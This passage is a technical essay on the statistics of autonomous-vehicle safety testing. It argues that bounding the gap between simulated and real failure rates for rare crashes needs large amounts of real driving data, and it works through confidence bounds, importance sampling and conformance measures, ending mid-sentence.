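# Why bounding the simulation-to-reality gap in rare failures takes scarce real data

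## Simulated and real failure rates

Driverless cars, drones and warehouse robots increasingly run on software that is trained on data rather than written as explicit rules. Nobody can tell from reading such software how often it will fail, so developers have to test it, and they do much of this in simulators. A driving simulator reproduces roads, weather, sensors and other road users while the actual driving software steers a virtual car. Counting the crashes gives a failure rate for the simulated world only. To make a claim about real streets, a developer must also establish an upper limit on how much the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one. One argument against relying on simulators is that establishing this limit takes real data from the rare situations where failures happen, and a developer who has those data hardly needs the simulator.

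### Why developers simulate rare failures

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock estimated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. That would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. Fleets are much larger now, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports more than 200 million driverless miles, alongside tens of billions of simulated ones. Still, a developer would like to know the failure rate before the cars carry passengers.

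Real tests also endanger people, and the situations of interest do not occur on demand, such as Waymo's example of a vehicle suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway. Waymo (2026) gave tornadoes and a stray elephant as further examples when it presented its World Model, a simulator that generates camera and lidar data with AI. Simulated driving is also fast. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha et al., 2018) describes a highway simulator that ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. At that speed, a thousand processors can simulate a year of driving in under twenty minutes.

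### What the two rates measure

A scenario is one situation the system may meet, including all the conditions that affect the outcome. If a pedestrian is crossing the road, those conditions could be the pedestrian's pace, the low sun, the wet road and the error in the sensor readings. The operational distribution describes how often each scenario occurs in real use. The scenarios that end in failure form the failure region. The tester decides whether a failure means, for example, any collision or only a collision with injuries.

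The real failure rate, p_real, is the probability that the system fails in a scenario drawn from the operational distribution. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define it as a weighted sum. Write f(x) for the frequency of scenario x, and let R(x) be 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it does not. Then

p_real = Σ f(x) R(x),

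where the sum runs over all scenarios. In other words, the failure rate is the share of real use that falls inside the failure region. If the vehicle fails only when a child runs out from behind a parked van at dusk, and one crossing in 100,000 is like that, p_real is 1 in 100,000.

The simulated failure rate, p_sim, is calculated in the same way and with the same frequencies, but with S(x) in place of R(x). S(x) is 1 if the system fails in the simulated version of x. R and S can disagree. The simulator may render the dusk too brightly, so that the virtual car detects the child in time, or it may produce a crash that real brakes would have prevented. The discrepancy is the real failure rate minus the simulated one, p_real − p_sim. A positive discrepancy means the simulator makes the system look safer than it is.

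Both sums depend on f, which is itself an estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues learned theirs from recordings of American highway traffic, and they warn that the simulated accident rate is meaningful only to the extent that such frequencies can be estimated. Zhao and colleagues list estimating these frequencies as an open problem, since new roads and roadworks keep changing them. The arithmetic below assumes that the developer's f is correct.

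### Confidence bounds and the rule of three

A developer observes a number of failures in a number of trials, and can use that count to compute an upper confidence bound on the true failure rate. A 95% upper bound comes from a method that, over many repetitions of the whole test, gives a number at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, point out that validity alone is not enough, since the interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true rate but gives no information about it. They also show that the usual textbook formula, which is based on the normal distribution, can fall short of its stated confidence level when failures are rare. The exact Clopper-Pearson method always reaches its stated level, though its bounds tend to be higher than necessary. For a 95% upper bound,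 it finds the highest failure rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing as few failures as were observed, or fewer.

When the test shows no failures at all, the exact method reduces to a line of algebra. If the system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

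Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any higher rate, n trials would all pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. So after n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

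The developer of a driverless vehicle who wants to claim a real failure rate below 1 in 100,000 scenarios can test this directly with natural trials, which are real trials whose scenarios come from the operational distribution, as in ordinary driving. By the rule of three, 3/n must be at most 1/100,000, so the developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 474,000 trials. Even a vehicle with a true rate of 1 in a million, ten times better than the target, has roughly a one in four chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. The calculation also assumes that nothing changes during the trials, but developers update their software constantly.

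The developer then runs 100 million scenarios in the simulator and counts 100 failures, which puts p_sim at about 1 in a million, a tenth of the target. According to O'Kelly and colleagues, plain random simulation needs on the order of 1/(pε²) runs to estimate a rate p to within a relative error ε. With p at 1 in a million and ε at 10%, this comes to 100 million runs. For 100 failures in that many runs, the exact method gives a 95% upper bound on p_sim of about 1.18 in a million.

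### The two terms

The real rate is, trivially, the simulated rate plus the discrepancy:

p_real = p_sim + (p_real − p_sim)

If p_sim is at most u and the discrepancy is at most d, then p_real is at most u + d. The developer needs this inequality, or one like it, to make any claim about the real world.

If u and d each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, whether or not the two errors are related. Two 95% bounds therefore give a 90% bound on the real rate, as Zhao and colleagues note in deriving the same result. A developer who wants 95% confidence overall has to split the permitted 5% between u and d. Running many simulations helps a little here. With 100 failures in 100 million runs, the bound on p_sim at 99.9% confidence is still only about 1.35 in a million, which leaves nearly the whole 5% for d.

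Zhao and colleagues work through an invented example with much more common events. They count near misses, trials in which a safety margin became small without a crash, as failures. A simulator produces 1,415 near misses in 50,000 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0% for the simulated rate. They then allow the real rate to differ from the simulated rate by two percentage points in either direction, which widens the interval for the real rate to between 0.7% and 5.0%. This allowance is nearly fourteen times the allowance for sampling error.

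Roboticists have stated the inequality as a theorem. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) prove bounds on a robot's failure probability that hold however complicated the robot is, because they depend only on the number of runs, the number of failures and the chosen confidence. The basic version assumes that the simulator matches reality exactly, which they say never quite happens. The realistic version assumes that the real rate exceeds the simulated one by at most some amount α, and raises the bound by α. The user has to supply α, which Vincent and colleagues concede "may be challenging" to specify precisely, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to estimate it.

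### More simulation shrinks only the first term

In the running example, u is 1.18 in a million and the target is 10 in a million, which leaves room for a discrepancy of about 8.8 in a million. If the developer runs a billion scenarios instead of 100 million and sees 1,000 failures, the bound u falls to about 1.05 in a million. With infinitely many runs, u would fall to 1 in a million, and the room for the discrepancy would grow only from 8.8 to 9 in a million. More simulation therefore makes almost no difference to what the developer still has to show. Zhao and colleagues make the general point by dividing the difference between a simulated and a real estimate into the sampling error in each and the simulator's bias. More data reduce the sampling errors, but reducing the bias requires a better simulator.

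More efficient sampling has the same limit, though it saves a lot of computing. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck's software in simulations where another vehicle cuts in ahead. The simulator added random errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 ordinary runs, which took 26 hours, the truck never crashed. At that pace, 100 million runs would take about 150 years. The researchers then trained one program to search for sensor errors that cause a crash, and another to generate a varied set of them. The first caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs and the second in 3.1%.

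Neither percentage is a failure rate, because neither program picks sensor errors as often as they would naturally occur. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, then weights each result by the scenario's frequency in the operational distribution divided by its frequency in the test. Suppose that all the simulated failures in the running example lie in a risky slice that makes up one scenario in a thousand, and that one in a thousand scenarios within the slice fails. The tester takes half the runs from that slice and half from the full distribution. Each scenario in the slice then appears about 500 times too often, so each failure counts for 1/500. About 200,000 runs will produce 100 failures, compared with 100 million runs without importance sampling, and the estimated failure rate is still 100 × (1/500) / 200,000, or 1 in a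 million.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove that this weighted average has no systematic error and derive a confidence bound for it. Their proof requires the mixture because drawing a fixed share of the runs from the ordinary distribution limits how large any weight can be. How much the method reduces the number of runs needed depends on how well the tester guesses where the failures are. In a simulated braking task, the bound approached the failure rate much faster than the bound from plain counting did. For a simulated quadrotor, where the guess was rougher and the failure rate was near 1.37%, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain counting.

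A search can also concentrate on one kind of crash. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) trained a single model to generate collisions at a crossroads. Cars from the north caused most of the crashes. The model underrepresented the other three directions, which the researchers corrected by training a separate model for each. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests driving systems, said they already use related rare-event methods but struggle when a scenario has very many variables. The fallback is still to count failures on a huge scale, as in the running example.

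All of this concerns u. Dietrich and colleagues check their bounds against a "true" failure probability calculated from 100 million further runs of the same simulation. Warner and colleagues assumed that the truck's sensor errors grow with distance and treated them as the worst a specification would allow, rather than measuring the real sensors' errors. This is a reasonable way to look for faults, but it leaves open how often the real truck would crash. The certification company DNV, whose researcher Vegard Flovik worked on the method with Dietrich, acknowledges in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the guarantee depends on the simulator, or the physical test setup, reflecting the real system well enough. Waymo simulates many miles of driving, but writes that driving without a human on board reveals situations that simulations might smooth over.

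The developer in the example therefore needs evidence that the discrepancy is at most about 9 in a million, and at least some of that evidence has to come from outside the simulator. What kind of real data could provide it, and how much would the developer need?

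## Ways to measure the gap between simulation and reality

How much real data the developer needs depends on what the developer compares. Engineers use "the gap" to mean the difference between the real and simulated failure rates, the distance between a real and a simulated run of the same scenario, or the distance between the distributions of real and simulated runs. Only the difference in failure rates has to stay below 9 in a million. The two distances can bound that difference, but only if they are small enough.

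Few studies of the gap measure safety outcomes. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) surveyed 235 studies that measure the gap for driving systems or try to reduce it. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, for example how well an object detector performs on real and simulated images, and 96 compared driving behaviour, such as speed or path. Only 34 reported safety outcomes, and 26 reported a collision rate. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that reducing a discrepancy in images or traffic does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests give the same verdict.

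### Missed failures and false alarms

Subtracting the sum for the simulated failure rate from the sum for the real one gives

p_real − p_sim = Σ f(x) [R(x) − S(x)].

The bracket is 0 wherever simulation and reality agree. It is 1 for a missed failure, a scenario in which the system fails in reality but not in simulation, and −1 for a false alarm, where the system fails only in simulation. So the discrepancy is

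p_real − p_sim = m − a,

where m is the probability that a scenario drawn from the operational distribution is a missed failure, and a is the probability that it is a false alarm.

Experiments have found both false alarms and missed failures. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports eight runs on a real track of two tests in which a self-driving car had behaved unsafely in simulation. Five runs were unsafe, including one in which the car kept inching forward and hit the test pedestrian. The other three were false alarms. In another test, which was safe in simulation, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres on the track. In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco and colleagues compared a scaled-down car with its simulated twin and found missed failures, as the neural network driving it made some errors only in the physical world. They suspect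 the causes were changes in lighting, friction and mechanical delays, which are difficult to simulate accurately.

Missed failures and false alarms can cancel out. Suppose the simulator with the overly bright dusk, which never reproduces the crash with the child, also makes wet brakes too weak, so the virtual car hits cyclists whom the real car would avoid. If each situation makes up one scenario in a million, the real and simulated failure rates are both 1 in a million and the discrepancy is zero, although the two failure regions share no scenarios.

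The developer in the running example counted 100 crashes in 100 million simulated scenarios. That count fits all three of the cases below, with rates per million scenarios:

| | Failures in both | Missed failures | False alarms | Simulated rate | Real rate | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Case B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Case C | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 11 |

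In case C the vehicle misses its target of 10 in a million. In case B it meets the target, and a claim about the overall failure rate would be correct. But the balance between the simulated and real rates is easily upset. A developer who sees the simulated crashes will fix them, here by making the car brake earlier on wet roads. The simulated rate then falls to zero while the real rate stays at 1 in a million, so the discrepancy grows even though the simulator hasn't changed. Moving the cars to a drier city would also upset the balance, because it changes f.

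To find an upper bound on the real rate, the developer can ignore false alarms. Every real failure either also occurs in simulation or is a missed failure, so p_real is at most p_sim + m, and the developer only needs to show that m is below 9 in a million. Missed failures are harder to study than false alarms, because the developer can check each simulated failure to see whether it is a false alarm but has no list of the failures the simulator misses.

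Using several simulators doesn't solve this. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) ran tests in three simulators and counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all three. This helps engineers avoid wasting time on the quirks of one simulator. But the tests can't reveal a failure that none of the three reproduces, and the rule discards any real failure that only one reproduces.

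### The distance between paired trajectories

Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, object to comparing rates because of situations like case B. Two systems can meet a safety requirement about equally often and still behave completely differently. They propose comparing trajectories, which record the state of a system, such as a car's position, from moment to moment. The tester runs a paired trial, meaning the same scenario once in simulation and once in reality, and calculates the distance d between the two trajectories. This could be the largest separation between the real and the virtual car at any moment. The two systems are (ε, δ)-conformant if

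P( d(Y_sim, Y_real) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where Y_sim and Y_real are the two trajectories. With ε at half a metre and δ at 5%, the real car stays within half a metre of the virtual one for the whole run in at least 95% of paired trials.

Qin and colleagues prove that conformance carries a guarantee over from simulation to reality. Let C be the safety margin in a run, say the smallest clearance between the car and a pedestrian who walks the same path in both versions. If the two cars are never more than ε apart, their clearances can't differ by more than ε either. (The theorem also covers other margins, provided they don't change too abruptly with the trajectory.) The proof then takes three steps:

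1. Simulation shows that the clearance is at least c, except with probability δ_sim.
2. Paired trials show that the trajectories stay within ε of each other, except with probability δ.
3. The probability that at least one of these exceptions occurs is at most δ_sim + δ. In all other cases the real clearance is at least c − ε.

Therefore

P( C_real ≥ c − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ_sim − δ.

Using the theorem raises the developer's bound on the failure rate in two ways. First, c must be larger than ε to rule out a collision, so with an ε of half a metre the developer must count every simulated run with a clearance of half a metre or less as a failure. Those runs are more common than simulated crashes, so the simulated failure rate rises closer to the target. Second, the developer must add δ to the failure rate, because the theorem doesn't limit what the real car does in the share δ of scenarios where the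 trajectories diverge, and all of them might be crashes. In the running example, δ can therefore be at most about 9 in a million, even if counting the low-clearance runs as failures doesn't raise the simulated failure rate.

Could paired trials establish such a small δ? Qin and colleagues find ε with conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The tester runs k independent paired trials, sorts the k distances from smallest to largest and adds infinity to the end of the list as value k + 1. The method then picks the value at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 pairs and a δ of 5%, ε is the 95th smallest distance. The result is finite only if the position is no higher than k:

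(k + 1)(1 − δ) ≤ k, which means δ ≥ 1/(k + 1).

This limit arises because the next paired trial is as likely as any of the previous k to have the largest distance of all k + 1. In that case, which has probability 1/(k + 1), the earlier trials don't bound the distance. So 1,000 pairs are too few to certify a δ below about 1 in 1,000, however closely the trajectories match. Certifying a δ of 9 in a million takes at least 111,000 pairs.

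At a δ of 5%, 19 pairs are enough for a finite answer. Qin and colleagues tried the method on a simple mathematical model of a car. With 50 pairs they got an ε of 0.78, and with 3,000 pairs it fell only to 0.71. In 1,000 fresh trials, the distance stayed within the 50-pair limit 98.7% of the time and within the 3,000-pair limit 95.2% of the time. A few dozen pairs can therefore give a good idea of how far apart the trajectories usually are.

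The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the sets of paired trials that the tester might have collected, without a separate confidence level. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) provides one. It takes the largest of N measured gaps and proves that this value covers at least a share 1 − δ of all cases with confidence 1 − (1 − δ)^N. At 95% confidence, (1 − δ)^N = 0.05, which is the equation behind the rule of three, so δ is about 3/N. For a δ of 9 in a million, the developer would need about 333,000 paired trials. The developer could have confirmed the target without a simulator after 300,000 natural trials with no failures.

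Akella and colleagues measured the gap over a single time step instead of a whole run. They compared the motion of a four-legged robot, and of small robots in a Georgia Tech laboratory, with the predictions of a simple model. They then added random disturbances to the model, up to the size of the largest gap, and used it to design and check a controller. With that controller, the real robots got around obstacles without further tuning.

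Each step lasted a tenth of a second for the four-legged robot. With steps of that length, a 30-second driving scenario contains 300 steps, so each real run would provide 300 measurements. But the car can go wrong in any of them. If the developer adds up the risks, δ for a single step has to be 300 times smaller, or 3 in 100 million. Confirming that requires about 100 million steps, which is again 333,000 scenarios. The proof also assumes that the measurements are independent, but successive steps of the same drive resemble each other.

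Qin and colleagues also define a stricter kind of conformance, which limits the largest distance over all possible inputs and so would cover even the rarest scenario. Because no one can test every input, this guarantee depends on an assumption about how quickly the gap can change between tested points. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) relies on the same kind of assumption for a similar guarantee.

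### The distance between distributions

Paired trials are often impractical, since the tester has to recreate the same scenario in both worlds. A developer can instead collect real runs and simulated runs separately and compare the two distributions. One common measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event A:

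TV(P_real, P_sim) = max over A of | P_real(A) − P_sim(A) |.

The total variation distance between simulation and reality is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event, so their failure probabilities can differ by at most that distance. If the distance is at most τ, then p_real is at most p_sim + τ. The theorem by Vincent and colleagues requires the user to supply a limit of this kind. Because the whole difference could be additional failures, τ would have to be below 9 in a million.

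*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) uses a simulator to calculate a region that contains a drone's trajectory with a probability of at least 95%. If real flights differ from simulated ones by up to τ, this guarantee drops to 95% − τ, or 80% when τ is 0.15. The method can't guarantee a failure probability of τ or less, so a target of 1 in 100,000 would need a τ below 1 in 100,000.

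Hashemi and colleagues let the user specify τ, the allowance for the difference between simulation and reality. In their drone experiment, the "real" drone was a second simulation with stronger random disturbances. They chose τ in advance, then compared 300,000 trajectories to check that the actual difference, about 0.145, was within it. An error limit calculated without the allowance covered only 71% of the "real" drone's trajectories, short of the required 80%, while the limit with the allowance covered 89%. But the two experiments with a 99.99% guarantee both set τ to zero, so they allowed for no difference. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that τ is usually unknown in practice and suggest estimating it from data.

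Total variation also exaggerates harmless differences. If the virtual car always stops exactly 2 metres before a crossing and the real car always stops 1.99 metres before it, the distance is 1, the highest possible value, because the two cars never stop in the same place. The Wasserstein distance avoids this by taking into account how far apart the outcomes are. If each distribution is a heap of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the least work it takes to reshape one heap into the other, where work means the amount of sand multiplied by how far it has to move. In symbols,

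W(P_sim, P_real) = min E[ d(Y_sim, Y_real) ],

where E is the average and the minimum runs over all ways of matching simulated runs with real ones. For the two stopping cars, W is one centimetre.

A small Wasserstein distance limits the average displacement, but a few runs can still be very far off. Suppose that a car in simulation normally passes pedestrians with a clearance D. Turning a share q of these runs into collisions means moving them by D, which costs q × D. If the developer knows only that the real distribution lies within a radius r of the simulated one, q can be as large as

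q = r/D.

With a clearance of 2 metres and a radius of one centimetre, q is 1 in 200. So even if a simulator is accurate to a centimetre on average, one run in 200 could end in a collision. To keep q below 9 in a million, the radius would have to be 0.018 millimetres. In general, r/D has to be as small as the failure rate the developer wants to show. The true worst case is worse, because some simulated runs already come close to a collision and have to be moved less to become one.

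Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, study how to calculate this worst case efficiently. They start from the known result that the highest failure probability within the radius equals the simulated probability of an enlarged failure region, which also includes everything within a certain distance of failure. That distance grows with the radius. For a driving simulator, this would mean counting simulated near misses as crashes.

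Ahn and colleagues use a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages the squared displacements and then takes the square root. Moving a share q of the runs by D now gives a distance of √q × D, so within a radius r, q can be as large as (r/D)². For a clearance of 2 metres and a q of 9 in a million, the radius is 6 millimetres rather than 0.018 millimetres. This larger radius is not as easy to achieve as it sounds, because squaring gives large errors more weight. A simulator that is perfect except in 9 scenarios in a million, where it is off by 2 metres, already has a distance of 6 millimetres. To show that the distance is smaller, the developer would have to rule out such errors.

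They also prove that the worst-case probability declines slowly as failures get rarer. For a quantity that follows a normal distribution, the probability of a value more than six standard deviations above the average is about 1 in a billion. With a radius of one hundredth of a standard deviation, the worst-case probability is at least (0.01/6)², or about 2.8 in a million, which is nearly 3,000 times higher. So for rare events, the worst-case probability depends mostly on the radius. Ahn and colleagues simply set the radius to 0.001 in a toy example and 0.01 in an example about losses on a portfolio of options.

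Modellers in this tradition deliberately choose the radius by judgement. *Robust Analysis in Stochastic Simulation* (Ghosh and Lam, 2015) develops worst-case bounds for situations with too little data, and the modeller sets the radius to express how uncertain the model is. The paper also mentions a way to derive a radius from data, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. For a single quantity such as clearance, this is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the real and simulated probabilities of falling below the threshold. Since a crash is a clearance of zero, the distance also limits the discrepancy in crash probability. The standard 95% limit after n real trials is about 1.36/√n when the two distributions are the same, so reducing it to 9 in a million would take about 23 billion real trials. The developer's problem doesn't need most of these trials, which are required because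 the limit also has to hold for ordinary clearances, where random variation is much larger.

A developer without such data can still assume a radius or a value for the gap. Chen and Weng (2026) note in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* that the bound by Vincent and colleagues relies on such an assumption and is valid only if the assumed gap is correct.

### Average agreement and the failure region

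Developers who want to show that a simulator is realistic usually report an average, such as the mean distance between real and simulated paths or the share of tests with the same outcome. Let π be the share of scenarios that lie in the real failure region. The average agreement over all scenarios is then

G = (1 − π) G_outside + π G_inside,

where G_outside and G_inside are the average agreement outside and inside that region, on a scale from 0 to 1. If π is 1 in 100,000, a simulator that gets every real failure wrong loses only 0.001 percentage points compared with one that gets every failure right. A program that printed "no crash" for every scenario, without simulating anything, would be correct 99.999% of the time.

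Average errors in metres have the same weakness. If the virtual car is off by 5 metres in every scenario in the failure region, the mean error rises by only 0.05 millimetres. A correlation between simulated and real safety margins also depends almost entirely on ordinary driving. So a developer can measure excellent average agreement even if the simulator reproduces none of the real failures.

The simulator may still be accurate about failures. It uses the same model of the brakes for routine and emergency stops, so a developer who has confirmed its accuracy in routine stops has some reason to trust it in emergencies. But failures tend to happen in unusual conditions, such as glare or a slippery road, which Stocco and colleagues found difficult to reproduce. Whether accuracy in ordinary driving carries over to failures depends on how the simulator works and what causes the failures. The average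 can't show whether it does, because nearly all of the trials behind it took place outside the failure region.

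## Why ordinary real data cannot bound the gap in rare failures

Under four premises, no statistic calculated from the same drives, whether an average or something more sophisticated, can bound the gap in rare failures. This holds however much simulation the developer adds.

### The premises

1. The target failure rate is tiny. In the running example it is 1 in 100,000 scenarios, and the developer can afford perhaps 10,000 real trials.
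2. Every real trial is a natural trial. The developer may replay each one in the simulator to make a paired trial, but takes the scenarios as they come.
3. The developer assumes nothing about how simulation and reality agree in scenarios that nobody has tried in reality.
4. The claim must hold with a stated confidence, here 95%, whatever the real world turns out to be like.

The developer therefore needs hundreds of thousands of real trials, roughly a small multiple of 1 divided by the target rate, and no amount of simulation lowers this number by much.

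Software that passes a test can still fail in a very similar scenario. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that digital systems can respond to a small change of input with a large change of output, and that they tend to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. A car that copes with glare and with wet roads may still fail on a wet road in glare. An engineer from another field would probably object to the premise about untested scenarios, because someone who has loaded a bridge with 40 tonnes doesn't need to try 39. But the premise describes a developer who has no theory of where the software breaks, or has one and doesn't trust it enough to stake lives on it.

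### Two worlds with the same data

A developer with unlimited computing power would know the simulated outcome of every scenario, and therefore the exact value of p_sim, which we take to be 1 in a million. We can then compare two ways the real world could be.

In the first world, reality matches the simulator in every scenario, so the real failure rate is also 1 in a million, a tenth of the target.

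In the second world, reality matches the simulator except in a set D of scenarios with total probability q. The real car crashes in all of them, while the virtual car gets through safely. These missed failures raise the real failure rate to p_sim + q. If q is 9 in a million, the real rate is 10 in a million, and the vehicle is no longer below its target.

D might contain cases involving "ghost objects", which a lidar detects although nothing is there. *Empirical Simulation Validation* (2023), a presentation by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), warns that the sensor models in use underrepresented them. Suppose that one pattern of ghost objects makes the car brake hard in front of a lorry, and that this happens in 9 scenarios in a million.

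The developer runs n natural trials, then uses the results and everything known from simulation to compute a 95% upper bound on the real failure rate. The proof holds for any statistical method that gives such a bound.

1. Each natural trial falls outside D with probability 1 − q, so all n of them do with probability (1 − q)^n.
2. When that happens, the developer has the same data in both worlds. The real outcomes are the same and so are the simulated ones. The method therefore gives the same bound.
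3. In the second world, any bound below 10 in a million is wrong. A valid 95% method gives a wrong bound at most 5% of the time.
4. In the first world, the method can therefore give a bound below 10 in a million in at most 5% of cases, plus the cases in which at least one trial fell inside D.

In symbols,

P(useful bound in the first world) ≤ 0.05 + 1 − (1 − q)^n.

With 10,000 trials and q at 9 in a million, (1 − q)^n is about 0.914, and the right-hand side is about 0.14. So a developer with a perfect simulator and a vehicle ten times safer than required still has at most a 14% chance of proving that the vehicle meets the target. To raise that limit to 95%, (1 − q)^n has to fall to 0.10, which takes about 256,000 trials. The obvious procedure is to accept the vehicle if no paired trial shows a disagreement. This needs (1 − q)^n to be at most 0.05, which takes about 333,000 trials by the rule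 of three, with q in place of the failure rate.

Simulated runs can't help because they have the same results in both worlds. A billion more runs, or a better search for simulated crashes, would improve the developer's estimate of a quantity that the proof already assumes is known.

A run of 333,000 natural trials contains, on average, three scenarios from D. Only those scenarios help tell the two worlds apart, because every other trial would have the same outcome in either. Bounding the discrepancy therefore takes real data from the rare situations where failures happen. The developer doesn't know in advance which situations these are, so they have to collect enough ordinary driving data to be fairly sure of including some.

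The proof holds even if the second world, in which the simulator is perfect everywhere except where nobody has looked, seems contrived or unlikely. It requires only that the developer has no grounds for excluding that world. A developer who does have such grounds has dropped the premise about untested scenarios. The developer's argument then depends on those grounds, which need to be checked separately. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI models that predict how an environment will develop, lists rare physical events, the dynamics of motors and brakes, and human responses among the things that ordinary simulation does not capture by itself. It calls for statistical or formal links between simulated and real-world claims, which the field still lacks.

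### A method that is valid for any simulator

The limit also holds for methods built to get as much as possible out of simulators. Chen and Weng calculate an interval for a robot's real performance with a betting game. For each candidate value of the failure rate, an imaginary gambler bets against that value before each real trial, and a bank of simulators determines the size and direction of the bet. If the gambler's wealth grows twentyfold, the method rules out the candidate at 95% confidence. Because only real outcomes settle the bets, the interval is valid even if every simulator in the bank is wrong. After each trial, the method gives more weight to the simulators that best predicted the outcome.

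For ordinary measures of performance, good bets produce narrower intervals. Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data, on a humanoid robot following joystick commands, and on recorded tests of a four-legged robot and a mobile arm. Its intervals were on average about half as wide as those from the comparison methods. With 30 real trials or fewer, they were about a third narrower.

The method never allows a bet that could bankrupt the gambler, so a trial without a failure can multiply the wealth by at most 1/(1 − p), where p is the candidate rate. After n such trials the wealth is at most 1/(1 − p)^n, which reaches 20 only if (1 − p)^n is 0.05 or less. This is again the equation behind the rule of three, so n trials without a failure can't bring the upper limit below about 3/n, whatever the simulators predict.

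A developer who uses less real data needs another source of knowledge about the gap. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) compares ways to train a controller in an optimistic simulator and transfer it safely to a "production" environment, which in these experiments is a second, less forgiving simulation. Dejavu, a method that works regardless of the simulator's quality, could use up to 10 million steps of production data on the larger tasks. SPiDR used no production data, but to stay safe it needed a pessimism penalty that the researchers tuned separately for each production environment. Tuning that penalty well requires knowing something about the environment.

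### Why the simulator becomes redundant

Suppose the developer runs 10,000 paired trials, and simulation and reality agree in every one. By the rule of three, the probability m of a missed failure is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Adding the bound on the simulated failure rate gives an upper bound of about 301 in a million on the real failure rate, 30 times the target.

The real trials alone give a slightly lower limit than the pairs do. At a simulated failure rate of 1 in a million, there is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 scenarios led to a simulated crash. In that case, since every pair agreed, none led to a real crash either. The developer then has 10,000 real trials without a failure, which are enough on their own to put the real failure rate below 300 in a million. Including the simulated results raises that limit by 1.18 in a million and uses up part of the permitted 5%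 error.

More pairs don't change the comparison. After n failure-free pairs the limit is u + 3/n with the simulator and 3/n without it.

If a real failure occurs and the simulator reproduces it, the two limits differ. The limit on missed failures stays at 3/n because the pair agrees, while the direct limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n. This case rarely arises with 10,000 trials, because a vehicle that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing even once in that many.

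The redundancy also applies only to the bound. A simulated crash that exposes a real fault is useful even if no one can say how many faults remain.

### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Zhao and colleagues propose a procedure for certifying a simulator with a limited number of real trials, and their worked example allows a direct check of the redundancy. Let r be the failure rate estimated from real trials and s the rate estimated from simulated ones. A simulator achieves (ε, α)-Risk Estimation Fidelity if

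P( |s − r| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α.

Here ε is a difference between two failure rates, unlike the ε in conformance, which is a distance between trajectories. If the simulator passes, the developer runs it as many times as they like and widens the resulting interval by ε on each side.

In the near-miss example, the tester drives 500 real scenarios and counts 17 near misses, so r is 3.4%, with a standard error of 0.81 percentage points. The tester sets ε at two percentage points and α at 5%. A first batch of 2,000 simulated runs produces 45 near misses, or 2.25%. Treating both estimates as normally distributed, Zhao and colleagues calculate an 83% probability that the two lie within two points of each other. This is below the required 95%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of runs raises the probability to 91%, which is still too low. The tester then improves the simulator, and it just passes,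 with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%. With ε added, the 50,000 further runs give an upper limit of 4.975% for the real rate, at 90% confidence.

The 500 real scenarios are enough to calculate a limit without any of this. By the same normal approximation, the 90% interval reaches up to

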